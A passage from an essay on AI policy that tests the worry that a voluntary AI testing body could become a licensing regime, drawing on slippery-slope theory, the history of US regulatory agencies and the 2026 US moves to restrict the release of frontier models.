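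Another complaint about slippery slope arguments is that they would rule out almost any use of government power. Volokh partly concedes this. A police force can become the instrument of a police state, but societies accept that risk because they need police. He weighs the risk of a slippery slope against a measure's benefits, so a skeptic could accept his reasoning and still support a testing body.

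Enoch (2001), in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, argues that if people are bad at sticking to distinctions, a premise slippery-slope arguments rely on, they will also be bad at telling good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones and should avoid them altogether. Volokh thinks considering indirect consequences still helps, especially if voters use rules of thumb and take cues from interest groups that have more time to study policy.

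One of his rules is to presume against even modest proposals from groups that openly want much more. A skeptic following it would be wary of any reporting duty that ControlAI supported. That shortcut is reasonable for a voter with five minutes, but poor for a legislator who can study the bill. The interest groups that supply the cues also have reasons to exaggerate, so Enoch's objection still has some force.

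Volokh also acknowledges, but sets aside, two effects that work in the opposite direction. Refusing the first step can bring about the later one if voters turn against the politicians who blocked a modest reform. Taking the first step can also make the later one harder. For example, gun registration might energize gun owners, or work so badly that former supporters of gun control lose faith in it. Volokh's list therefore shows how a testing body could raise the chance of restrictions, but it can't show that it would do so on balance.

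Fear that a measure will lead to restrictions can defeat it even when most people think the measure itself is good. To reduce this fear, Volokh suggests constitutional limits on the later step, or bargains in which both sides win something. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June* notes that the US Supreme Court later set such a limit for guns by holding confiscation unconstitutional in 2008, though the vote was 5–4 and a future court might overrule the decision. A comparable bargain on AI would pair a new reporting duty with the repeal of some existing AI rule, so that neither side could present the result as a victory.

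### Do agencies want to grow?

Economists once tended to assume that officials selflessly corrected market failures, as The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) recalls. William Niskanen helped replace that picture with one of a self-interested official. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), he assumed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest possible budget, because salary, reputation, power and patronage all rise with it. He thought this was roughly true even of officials who mainly want to serve the public, since they need money to do it.

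In Niskanen's model, the bureau offers the legislature its entire output for a lump sum, which the legislature can only accept or reject. The bureau can then expand well past the point where extra output is worth the extra cost, as long as the whole package is worth its price. In one of his examples, a competitive industry would produce 100 units, while a bureau facing the same demand and costs would produce about 167, and its budget would absorb the whole value of the service to the public. Niskanen also expected officials to spend a good deal of time promoting demand for what their bureaus produce.

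On this theory, an AI testing body would run more tests than are worthwhile and play up the dangers that justify them. It is less clear that the theory predicts restrictions. A budget-maximizing laboratory would benefit from compulsory testing, which guarantees it work, but not from a ban that left it with nothing to test.

The theory itself has not held up well. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, object that Niskanen in effect lets the bureau make the final budget decision, when legislators make that decision and can bargain. When they added legislators to the model, budget-maximizing officials did not necessarily produce too much, and growth depended mainly on how legislators organized themselves and conducted oversight. McGuire (1981), in *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies*, derived two sets of predictions from Niskanen's theory and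 found that existing research on government activity supported neither.

In *Designing Agencies*, Gersen (2011) calls the evidence for empire building mixed. Officials may care more about their autonomy than their budgets, or may want an easier life. Agencies sometimes turn down power, as when the Environmental Protection Agency insisted it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases. An AI testing body that relies on companies to volunteer their models might also refuse licensing powers, for fear that companies would become less candid. Niskanen's account of bureaucrats therefore gives the foothold objection only weak support.

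### When a different coalition inherits the agency

Politicians can give an agency powers that its staff never wanted. Gersen, drawing on the political scientists Murray Horn, Kenneth Shepsle and Terry Moe, separates two risks legislators face when they create an agency: "bureaucratic drift", in which officials depart from what the legislators wanted, and "legislative drift", in which later legislators with different preferences undo the original agreement. Skeptics who worry about ambitious regulators are thinking of bureaucratic drift, but legislative drift is also possible. If Congress set up a testing body on the understanding that it would never license anything, a later Congress could abandon that understanding while keeping the staff and equipment.

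Precautions against one kind of drift can make the other worse. Close political supervision keeps officials in line with the legislators who created the agency, and later with whoever has replaced them. Insulating the agency protects the original agreement, but leaves officials freer to do as they like. Gersen cites research finding that American state legislatures use insulated boards more when members are less certain who will hold power next. de Figueiredo (1997) criticizes theories of this kind for ignoring differences in the electoral prospects of competing groups. A party that expects to win most elections, for example, has less reason to protect its agencies from politicians.

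The losing side in a legislative fight also helps design the agency. According to Wikisum's student notes on Moe's 1989 essay on bureaucratic structure, he argues that opponents ask for political control over the agency and for procedures that let them appeal and delay. He also argues that choices made at the start usually last longer than later ones. This gives AI skeptics a reason to bargain over a statute for CAISI instead of merely opposing it. Their choice of safeguards also matters, because a skeptic who insists on strong presidential control may regret it if a later president favors licensing.

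Foster and Warren argue in *From classical to progressive liberalism* that early American federal agencies made regulation possible by easing coalition partners' fear that power would shift between them. An AI skeptic might find little reassurance in this, since the result was more regulation.

### An option that somebody else can exercise

Supporters often describe capacity as an option that lets the government act if danger appears and do nothing if it doesn't. Leaving aside what it cost, an option never has negative value to its holder, because the holder can decline to use it. But it can harm someone who doesn't control whether it is used. If a homeowner gives a neighbor the right to buy the house at a fixed price, the neighbor will use it only when the house is worth more than that price, so the homeowner can only lose.

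Skeptics are partly in the homeowner's position. They benefit if the government uses its capacity well against a real danger, but a later government may also use it when they would have refused to, so the capacity can have negative value for them.

A small calculation shows how much this depends on what the skeptic believes. Some of the letters differ from those used earlier:

- p is the probability that the danger arrives.
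- B is the benefit of capacity if it does, and b the benefit if it doesn't.
- c is the cost of the capacity.
- q is the amount by which capacity raises the probability of an unjustified restriction.
- H is the harm that the restriction would do.

Capacity is worth having if

pB + (1 − p)b > c + (1 − p)qH.

The factor (1 − p) appears beside qH because the formula counts a restriction as unjustified only when the danger is absent. Solving for q gives the largest increase that the skeptic can tolerate:

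q = [pB + (1 − p)b − c] / [(1 − p)H].

Take some purely illustrative values: B = 100, b = 0.5, c = 0.1 and H = 40. At p = 1%, the expected benefits are 1 + 0.495. Subtracting the cost leaves 1.395, and dividing by 0.99 × 40 gives about 3.5%. The same calculation for other values of p gives:

| Probability of danger (p) | Largest tolerable increase in the chance of an unjustified restriction (q) |
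|---|---|
| 0 | 1 percentage point |
| 1% | about 3.5 percentage points |
| 5% | about 14 percentage points |

So a person who is certain that the danger is imaginary should refuse the capacity if it raises the chance of a bad restriction by more than one percentage point. A person who gives the danger a 5% chance can tolerate an increase about fourteen times as large. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to put a number on p, which leaves them with a limit close to the one in the top row.

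If H, the harm from the restriction, were ten times as large, every figure in the right-hand column would fall to a tenth of its size. The everyday benefit b has a large effect on the figures at the top of the table and very little on those at the bottom. If b were smaller than c, capacity would fail the strict no-regret test even with no risk of later restrictions.

q can also be negative, if a government with good information is less likely to panic. Suppose a testing body cuts the chance of an unjustified restriction by two percentage points. At p = 0, that adds 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 to its value and raises the net benefit from 0.4 to 1.2. Preventing unjustified restrictions would then give a committed skeptic a better reason to want the testing body than anything it does in an ordinary year. Whether q is positive or negative depends largely on whether harmful restrictions tend to grow out of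 existing agencies or come from legislatures responding to a disaster.

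## Do restrictions come from agencies or from crises?

The foothold objection holds only if institutions outlast the circumstances in which people agreed to them, and most people assume that government agencies do. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman tried to check this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He listed 175 units of the US executive branch that existed in 1923 and found that only 27 of them, or 15%, had disappeared by 1973.

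Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He used the government's official directory to list 426 federal agencies founded between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them no longer existed. Lewis reports this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%.

Much of the gap comes from the choice of agencies. Kaufman compared snapshots from 1923 and 1973, so he missed every agency that began and ended between those years. He also looked only at executive departments, where agencies may be safer from termination than independent ones. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen point out in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (2010) that Kaufman admitted his selection leaned heavily toward continuity.

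Kaufman and Lewis also disagreed about what counts as the death of an agency. Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues explain in *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?* that Kaufman recorded a death only when the boundary around a group of officials had disappeared. Lewis also counted an agency as dead if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if its staff carried on, but he did not count a simple renaming. By his rule, the US AI Safety Institute survived its conversion into CAISI in June 2025, because it stayed where it was in the Commerce Department.

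Neither sample fits an AI testing body well. Lewis left out purely advisory bodies, research institutions and offices too small for the directory, and CAISI might have been excluded on any of these grounds. Two of his results are still useful. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to be terminated as those created by executive action, and the risk rose by about two-thirds when the president was from a different party than the president at the agency's founding. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalyzed the same agencies and found that the risk of termination peaks about five years after an agency starts work. They think politicians need that time to learn whether an agency is incompetent or disobedient. CAISI, which dates from late 2023, would reach that age around the end of 2028. The statute that Winter and Bullock want for it would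 probably make it much harder to remove.

But an agency's powers can outlast the agency. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the commission's remaining functions to a new board. When it abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, it divided the board's duties among three other bodies. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an authority. A skeptic who fears restrictions should therefore worry less about whether CAISI survives than about what powers anyone acquires while it exists.

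### Three bodies that began with information

The Bureau of Chemistry, a laboratory in the US Department of Agriculture, is the usual example of a research body that became a regulator. Harvey Wiley became the department's chief chemist in 1883. According to Young, in *The Long Struggle for the Law*, Wiley made food adulteration the bureau's main focus, at first because he thought it was fraud and later because he thought it was dangerous. He gave speeches around the country and organized a coalition of state food officials, doctors, women's clubs, journalists and sympathetic manufacturers. He also tested preservatives in experiments that newspapers reported as the work of a "Poison Squad".

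Wiley's campaign was not enough to get a law passed. FDA's *The 1906 Food and Drugs Act and Its Enforcement* counts nearly 100 food and drug bills introduced in Congress from 1879 onward. Two passed the House, but lobbyists for whiskey blenders and patent-medicine makers helped stop them. During the Spanish-American War of 1898, newspapers accused meatpackers of sickening American troops with "embalmed beef", but no general food law followed that scandal either.

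Then, in 1906, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the filth in Chicago's packing plants, and meat sales fell by half. Congress dealt with meat in a separate bill, but President Theodore Roosevelt insisted that the House also vote on the stalled food and drug bill. The Senate had already passed that bill, after Roosevelt asked for a law in December 1905. So the scandal broke a deadlock in the House over a bill that already had a great deal of support.

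*The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2004) tested three explanations for the law: public interest, capture by producers, and manipulation of information by the press and its allies in the bureaucracy. It found evidence for all three and concluded that the press and its bureaucratic allies were important to the law's timing. Wood's *The Strategic Use of Public Policy* shows that many food and drug manufacturers worked to get the law passed. Since companies wanted relief from contradictory state rules and from rivals selling cheaper, adulterated products, a federal law would probably have come without Wiley, though perhaps later and with someone else enforcing it.

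Wiley's bureau got the job of enforcing the act, but his authority soon shrank. His superior, the agriculture secretary, created a board in 1907 to set enforcement policy and another in 1908 to advise on the safety of additives. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not cover false claims about what a drug could cure. Wiley resigned in 1912.

The 1906 act regulated labels but did not require approval before a sale. The FDA, which succeeded the bureau, began campaigning for a stronger law in 1933. The bill was still stuck in Congress in 1937, when a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. The FDA could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied it contained alcohol, which it did not. The 1938 act made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and let them sell it after a waiting period unless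 the FDA objected.

In 1962 Congress replaced that arrangement with a requirement for active approval and made companies prove that their drugs worked. Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating drug prices since 1959, did more than the FDA to bring this about. His bill was in trouble until the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold abroad, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

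Labeling rules turned into licensing over 56 years, which is close to what the foothold objection predicts. Law estimates that the FDA now directly regulates between a fifth and a quarter of the American economy.

Disasters were more frequent in coal mining. An explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed 362 miners in December 1907. Congress created the Bureau of Mines in 1910 to study how to prevent such accidents, but the statute expressly denied it authority to inspect or supervise mines. After several explosions in 1940, Congress allowed the bureau's inspectors to enter coal mines and publish their findings, but not to order changes.

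The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in 1947, when an explosion killed 111 miners at Centralia, Illinois. Federal inspectors had already reported dangerous coal dust there but could not make the owners deal with it. Even then, Congress did little beyond encouraging compliance with a safety code. After another explosion killed 119 miners in Illinois in 1951, a 1952 law let inspectors order miners out when danger was imminent. An explosion that killed 78 at Farmington, West Virginia, in 1968 led to the 1969 act, which brought more frequent inspections and fines for violations. Miners and their political allies did most of the campaigning for these laws.

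In 1973 the Interior Department moved enforcement of mine safety rules to a separate agency because the Bureau of Mines also had to help the mining industry. When a new Republican majority closed the bureau in 1995, more than 1,200 people lost their jobs, according to Boin and colleagues, but the safety rules remained in force under another agency.

The Bureau of Corporations is the hardest case for the view that information-gathering is harmless. Congress created it in 1903 to investigate large companies. It could compel testimony but not regulate, and Theodore Roosevelt hoped that publicity would restrain the trusts, the huge combinations of companies that dominated industries such as oil. Only a year later, the bureau's head, James Garfield, recommended in his first annual report that companies doing business across state lines be required to have a federal license or franchise.

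Congress never passed Garfield's license, but the bureau's information helped the government enforce existing law. Its 1906 report on Standard Oil's secret discounts from railroads helped the government bring the case that broke up the company in 1911. In 1914 Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which took over the bureau's staff and investigations and gained the power to order companies to stop unfair methods of competition. No disaster prompted the change. It followed years of argument about monopoly, a 1912 election fought partly over the issue, and a Supreme Court decision that many in Congress thought had weakened antitrust law.

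| Step | Did the agency campaign for it? | Did a disaster or scandal come first? |
|---|---|---|
| Food and drug labeling, 1906 | Yes, for many years | Yes, the meatpacking scandal |
| Safety review of new drugs, 1938 | Yes, from 1933 | Yes, Elixir Sulfanilamide |
| Approval of new drugs, 1962 | A senator led the campaign | Yes, thalidomide |
| Inspection of coal mines, 1941 | Miners led the campaign | Yes, the explosions of 1940 |
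| Power to clear dangerous mines, 1952 | Miners led the campaign | Yes, the 1951 explosion |
| Frequent inspections and fines, 1969 | Miners led the campaign | Yes, the Farmington explosion |
| FTC, 1914 | Yes, for federal licensing | No |

Six of the seven steps followed a disaster or scandal, and agencies campaigned hard for only three, so by a simple count crises matter more. The mining cases are weaker evidence for this, because coal mines exploded so often in the first half of the twentieth century that a mining law passed in almost any year would have followed an explosion. The drug cases are better evidence, because Congress had stalled on a bill and then acted within months of a particular event.

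The count also leaves out how an agency can lead to restrictions without lobbying for them. The mine inspectors' reports showed that owners could ignore a known danger, which was an argument for giving inspectors more power, and the Bureau of Mines was a convenient place to put that power. If an AI testing body reported a serious flaw in a model and the developer released the model anyway, people could make the same argument, even if no one at the testing body wanted to.

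It is also unclear how much a skeptic should regret these restrictions, since they responded to real poisonings and explosions, while the foothold objection concerns restrictions imposed for dangers that don't materialize. The 1962 law comes closest to supporting the skeptic, because it may have been too strict even though the danger was real. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that it had reduced the number of new drugs introduced each year by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them, though other economists pointed out that the decline had begun before the law.

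### Bodies that never became regulators

These three histories are well known because each ended in regulation, so we cannot use them to estimate how often information bodies expand. To estimate that rate, somebody would have to list every federal research and information body that existed at some date, including the forgotten ones, and track what happened to each.

Many such bodies never acquired much power over anyone. The US Geological Survey has studied land and minerals since 1879 without becoming a mining regulator. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order an airline to change anything. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics researched farming until the Eisenhower administration abolished it. By Lewis's account, its forecasts of cotton prices had annoyed members of Congress, and the racial overtones of its community survey in Mississippi had annoyed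 Southern conservatives.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is the closest of these to an AI advisory body. Congress created it in 1972 to explain the likely effects of new technologies and legislation, and stopped funding it in 1995, after Republicans won control of both chambers. Republican leaders said this would save money in Congress's own budget. But Carpenter and Lewis report that many Republicans also resented the office for expanding into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care, an expansion the Democratic majority had overlooked.

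OTA therefore only partly supports the foothold objection. It took on more subjects, as the objection would predict, but it gained no power over companies in 23 years, and its expansion made enemies who helped close it. OTA also worked for Congress, where it had no obvious route to becoming a regulator, whereas CAISI is inside the Commerce Department, which already has power over exports. An administration that wanted to restrict AI could use CAISI's findings without giving CAISI any new power.

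### Do crises leave footholds behind?

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government grew in jumps, chiefly during the two world wars and the Great Depression. Each jump was only partly reversed, a pattern he called a ratchet. In his account, the public demands action in a crisis and officials take new powers. They often prefer controls to taxes, because a price ceiling or a military draft hides what a policy costs. When the crisis passes, the government dismantles much of what it set up. But some agencies, statutes and court rulings remain, and people have become used to a larger state, so growth resumes from a higher level.

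For example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for use against wartime enemies, but Franklin Roosevelt used it in peacetime to close the nation's banks in 1933. On this account, footholds are real but come mainly from emergencies, so a skeptic who blocked a testing body in a quiet year would have done little to prevent them.

The New Deal, Roosevelt's response to the Depression, fits Higgs's picture of a partial reversal. Boin and colleagues traced 63 federal organizations set up between 1933 and 1936. More than half lasted no longer than 12 years, and the eight relief organizations lasted about eight years on average. Presidents and Congresses from the Democratic Party, which had created the organizations, abolished 83% of those that disappeared. Only 16 were left in 2007, but they included the Social Security Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission,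 which matter far more than most of the organizations that disappeared.

The Federal Energy Administration (FEA) shows how an agency can exploit a crisis that is already over. The government set it up in rudimentary form in late 1973 to deal with the Arab oil embargo, and expected to need it for a couple of years. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) reports that the agency's head, Frank Zarb, kept warning of another embargo, and that Congress passed energy laws for the FEA to carry out. By 1976 its responsibilities included oil stockpiles, appliance labels and car efficiency standards. Its officials then cited these programs as reasons to keep the agency, although they had advocated most of them. It had about 3,500 employees, including 46 who dealt with Congress.

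Washington Monthly was a hostile source, and it considered a long embargo unlikely. There was no second Arab embargo, but the Iranian revolution caused another oil shock in 1979. Officials may be right about a danger even when they play it up for the sake of their budgets.

Higgs has critics, including Randall Holcombe, an economist who also dislikes large government. Holcombe's *The Growth of the Federal Government in the 1920s* (1996) argues that, leaving aside the winding down of war spending, federal activity expanded substantially in a decade of peace and prosperity. That suggests a steady pressure toward growth that crises only interrupt or speed up. Sweden built one of the world's largest welfare states although it stayed out of both world wars. Governments have also reversed large expansions of their powers. The United States dropped most price controls soon after the Second World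 War, and it deregulated airline fares in 1978 and later abolished the board that had set them.

Another difficulty is that crises are so common that almost any new law will have been passed around the time of one. Higgs partly addresses this by including a crisis that produced little lasting growth in government, the severe depression of the 1890s. He attributes this to the hostility of the period's leaders to intervention. But if beliefs decide whether a crisis enlarges the state, the crisis is only part of the explanation. Disasters can also lead to mild measures. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires companies to disclose their chemical releases but doesn't limit them.

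Higgs's argument is still strong enough that a skeptic shouldn't compare a testing body with a permanent absence of rules. Even without such a body, a cyberattack, a fraud or a frightening demonstration will probably lead people to demand rules at some point, whether or not AI becomes dangerous in the way safety campaigners expect.

### Would an unprepared government write worse rules?

The strongest reply to the foothold objection is therefore Winter and Bullock's warning about unprepared governments. But it should persuade a skeptic only if preparation makes the rules that follow a scare less harmful, because the skeptic doesn't believe in the dangers that preparation would help the government handle.

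American meat inspection is the best historical example I would expect a skeptic to like.

In the late nineteenth century, European countries banned American pork, claiming that it had caused epidemics of trichinosis, a parasitic disease. Young calls the claim exaggerated. Congress introduced federal inspection in 1890 and 1891 to reassure foreign buyers, not to protect Americans. An AI testing body could help developers in a similar way by showing that an alarming rumor about a model was false. But meat inspection was also a foothold, because Congress extended it to the domestic market after the scandal of 1906.

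The FEA is also evidence for the reply. No single federal agency was in charge of energy policy when the embargo began, so the government put one together in a hurry. According to Washington Monthly, its rules and audits became so complicated that they occupied thousands of people in government and industry full-time. A better-prepared government might have written simpler rules, though Congress and the White House set much of the policy that the agency had to administer.

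Thalidomide is harder for supporters of capacity building to explain, because the United States was unusually well prepared. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used the 1938 law to hold up the company's application while she asked for more evidence of safety, and the drug never went on general sale in the country. Congress still passed a much stricter law when it could have concluded that the existing one worked, which is not what we would expect if preparation reduced the demand for restrictions.

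Preparation can also leave officials with a list of powers they already want. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11, 2001 attacks, and the act included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had sought unsuccessfully in the 1990s. Experience does not guarantee good judgment either. Until the end of February 2020, the FDA's emergency rules kept most American laboratories from using COVID-19 tests they had developed themselves, even though the government's own test was faulty. The FDA made this mistake despite having plenty of experts, and an evaluation body without the power to block tests could not have made it.

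So four things would have to be true for capacity to reduce harmful restrictions:

1. A scare that leads to rules is reasonably likely, whether or not anyone builds the capacity.
2. Politicians listen to the testing body during the scare instead of going around it.
3. Its staff are willing to report that a model is safe, or that a narrow rule would be enough, even when alarm would bring them a larger budget.
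4. The harm avoided during scares outweighs any harm from restrictions that the body encourages in quiet times.

Some invented numbers show how these fit together. Suppose a scare leads to rules with an expected loss of 20 if the government is unprepared and 15 if it is prepared. In quiet times, the testing body raises the chance of a restriction costing 40 by two percentage points, which is an expected loss of 0.8. If s is the probability of a scare, capacity reduces the total harm when

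5s > 0.8(1 − s),

or when s is greater than about 14%. A skeptic who expects at least one serious AI scare in the coming years, even a false one, should then prefer the prepared government. But if preparation instead raises the expected loss after a scare from 20 to 22, because officials have a wish list ready, capacity increases the harm however likely a scare is.

The historical cases make the first condition look plausible, because disasters and scandals came before most of the restrictions. They give much less support to the second and third. Wiley, Garfield and Zarb each ran a body with good information about its subject and used that information to argue for a larger federal role. Congress had hired the meat inspectors of the 1890s for a different task, which was to reassure customers.

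## Did voluntary model testing in the United States become licensing in 2026?

Recent events in the United States come close to a test of the foothold objection. In August 2024 a federal laboratory with no power to block anything agreed to test AI models that two companies volunteered. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which runs that laboratory, forced one of the two to withdraw its newest models. Two weeks later the other held back a release at the government's request. By the end of June, then, at least two developers were waiting for official approval that no statute plainly required, which is de facto licensing. It is less clear that the testing program caused this, because Commerce acted under export-control law that is older than the laboratory.

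### A laboratory that changed hands

The laboratory, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on August 29, 2024. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their release, and planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

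President Trump revoked the Biden executive order behind the institute but kept the institute. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI, complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) assigned CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It also listed BIS, the department's export-control office, among the bureaus CAISI would regularly work with.

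On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had renegotiated the two older ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators could see what the models could do without them. Officials from other agencies could take part in the evaluations.

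### The order that Trump signed at the second attempt

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to selected organizations that maintain important software, under a program called Project Glasswing. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, cites press reports that the White House then stopped Anthropic from extending Mythos to more companies. He calls this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for one model, and notes that officials did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable.

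This matters for the foothold objection because officials managed to hold back a model before there was any executive order on testing, using only their informal influence over the company.

In May the administration prepared an order that would let developers volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested that month that the government would review AI models much as the FDA reviews drugs. The White House chief of staff publicly rebuked him. Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. He said the order could get in the way of America's lead over China.

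David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had called him that morning. Sacks worried that voluntary testing would work as a de facto licensing regime and slow down releases. According to a Politico story that Kahn cites, he also worried that a future administration could easily make the testing mandatory, which is the foothold objection. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also made last-minute calls. The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026) notes, however, that Musk and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, both said the conversations took place after Trump had made up his mind.

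Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the full text. Section 3 told several agencies to do two things within 60 days. They were to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They were also to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

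- ask whether a model it was developing was covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the first limited release, so the public might wait considerably longer.

The order gives CAISI no leading role and mentions NIST only as a body for the lead agencies to consult. Kahn cites a Washington Post account that the Commerce Department tried to keep its lead in model evaluation while intelligence agencies competed for the job. If CAISI's staff had hoped to use their testing program to expand their agency, as Niskanen's theory would predict, they lost ground to the NSA.

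Section 3 ends with a clause stating that it should not be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. One unnamed source told Axios that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for such language (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The source also credited Sacks with shortening the testing window and keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory.

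But the clause was already in the May draft, so Sacks did not win it as a concession between the two versions. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, quote the same words from a leaked copy of that draft. BGR, a lobbying firm, found in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the signed order was substantially the same as earlier drafts apart from the cut from 90 days to 30. Sacks helped to stop an order that already contained the clause, so he evidently didn't think it was enough to prevent licensing.

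The wording gives some reason for his doubt. The clause limits only what Section 3 authorizes, and Section 5 preserves every power agencies already have under other laws. An official who required a license under one of those laws would not have violated the order.

### Eighteen days in June

Ten days after the signing, an official did so.

Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on June 9: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers had all helped to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that the government had known about the planned release and had not objected (*How Amazon and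 the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

On Thursday evening, June 11, Amazon, a cloud provider and large investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the administration. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. A letter from Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. required a license before any foreign person, including foreign citizens working for Anthropic in the United States, could have access to either model. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quotes the letter's warning of "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models off for everyone.

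The government and Anthropic disagree about what made the export controls necessary. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the company for not taking the warnings seriously, while a source close to Anthropic says the company received no details and never refused to fix anything. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that Sacks defended the government, writing that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to repair the flaw or withdraw the model. Three weeks earlier, Sacks had helped to block a voluntary scheme because it might turn into licensing.

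Officials and Anthropic also disagree about how dangerous the workaround was. Officials told Fox Business that it opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes it as a way to get Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The company says that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but dozens of security practitioners also called the controls misguided, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

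On June 26, a second letter from Lutnick let certain trusted organizations use Mythos 5. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a post quoted by the Miami Herald, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is a licensing term, and it accurately describes the department's role during those 18 days.

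### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day of the partial reprieve for Mythos, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it was limiting the launch at the government's request and did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". The case involved no letter or penalty. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been planning an open launch. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the request followed concerns in two White House offices, and the administration was to approve customers case by case. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

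The delay was only 12 days, but OpenAI had a finished product it wanted to sell and waited for officials to say yes, even though no published rule required it to.

The framework meant to govern all this came later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, relays reports that the administration finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. It was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether a company that joined could still share models with foreign governments. UK AISI's early access to American models may depend on whether such sharing is allowed.

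### How a voluntary scheme can bind

Nobody has to join the framework, so its force depends on what happens to a company that stays out. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, points to two incentives in the order itself. The benchmark is classified, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose the trusted partners who get a model early, which makes taking part commercially valuable. Reddy acknowledges that a company might decline, betting that the government would do nothing, but he thinks the events of June made that unlikely.

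The threat that the government will use its other powers probably matters most. S&P Global (2026) reports that at a House hearing in July, a Democratic congressman asked how the government could compel the next company to come forward. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. An official had already told Axios in June that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. These statements make voluntary testing close to a requirement.

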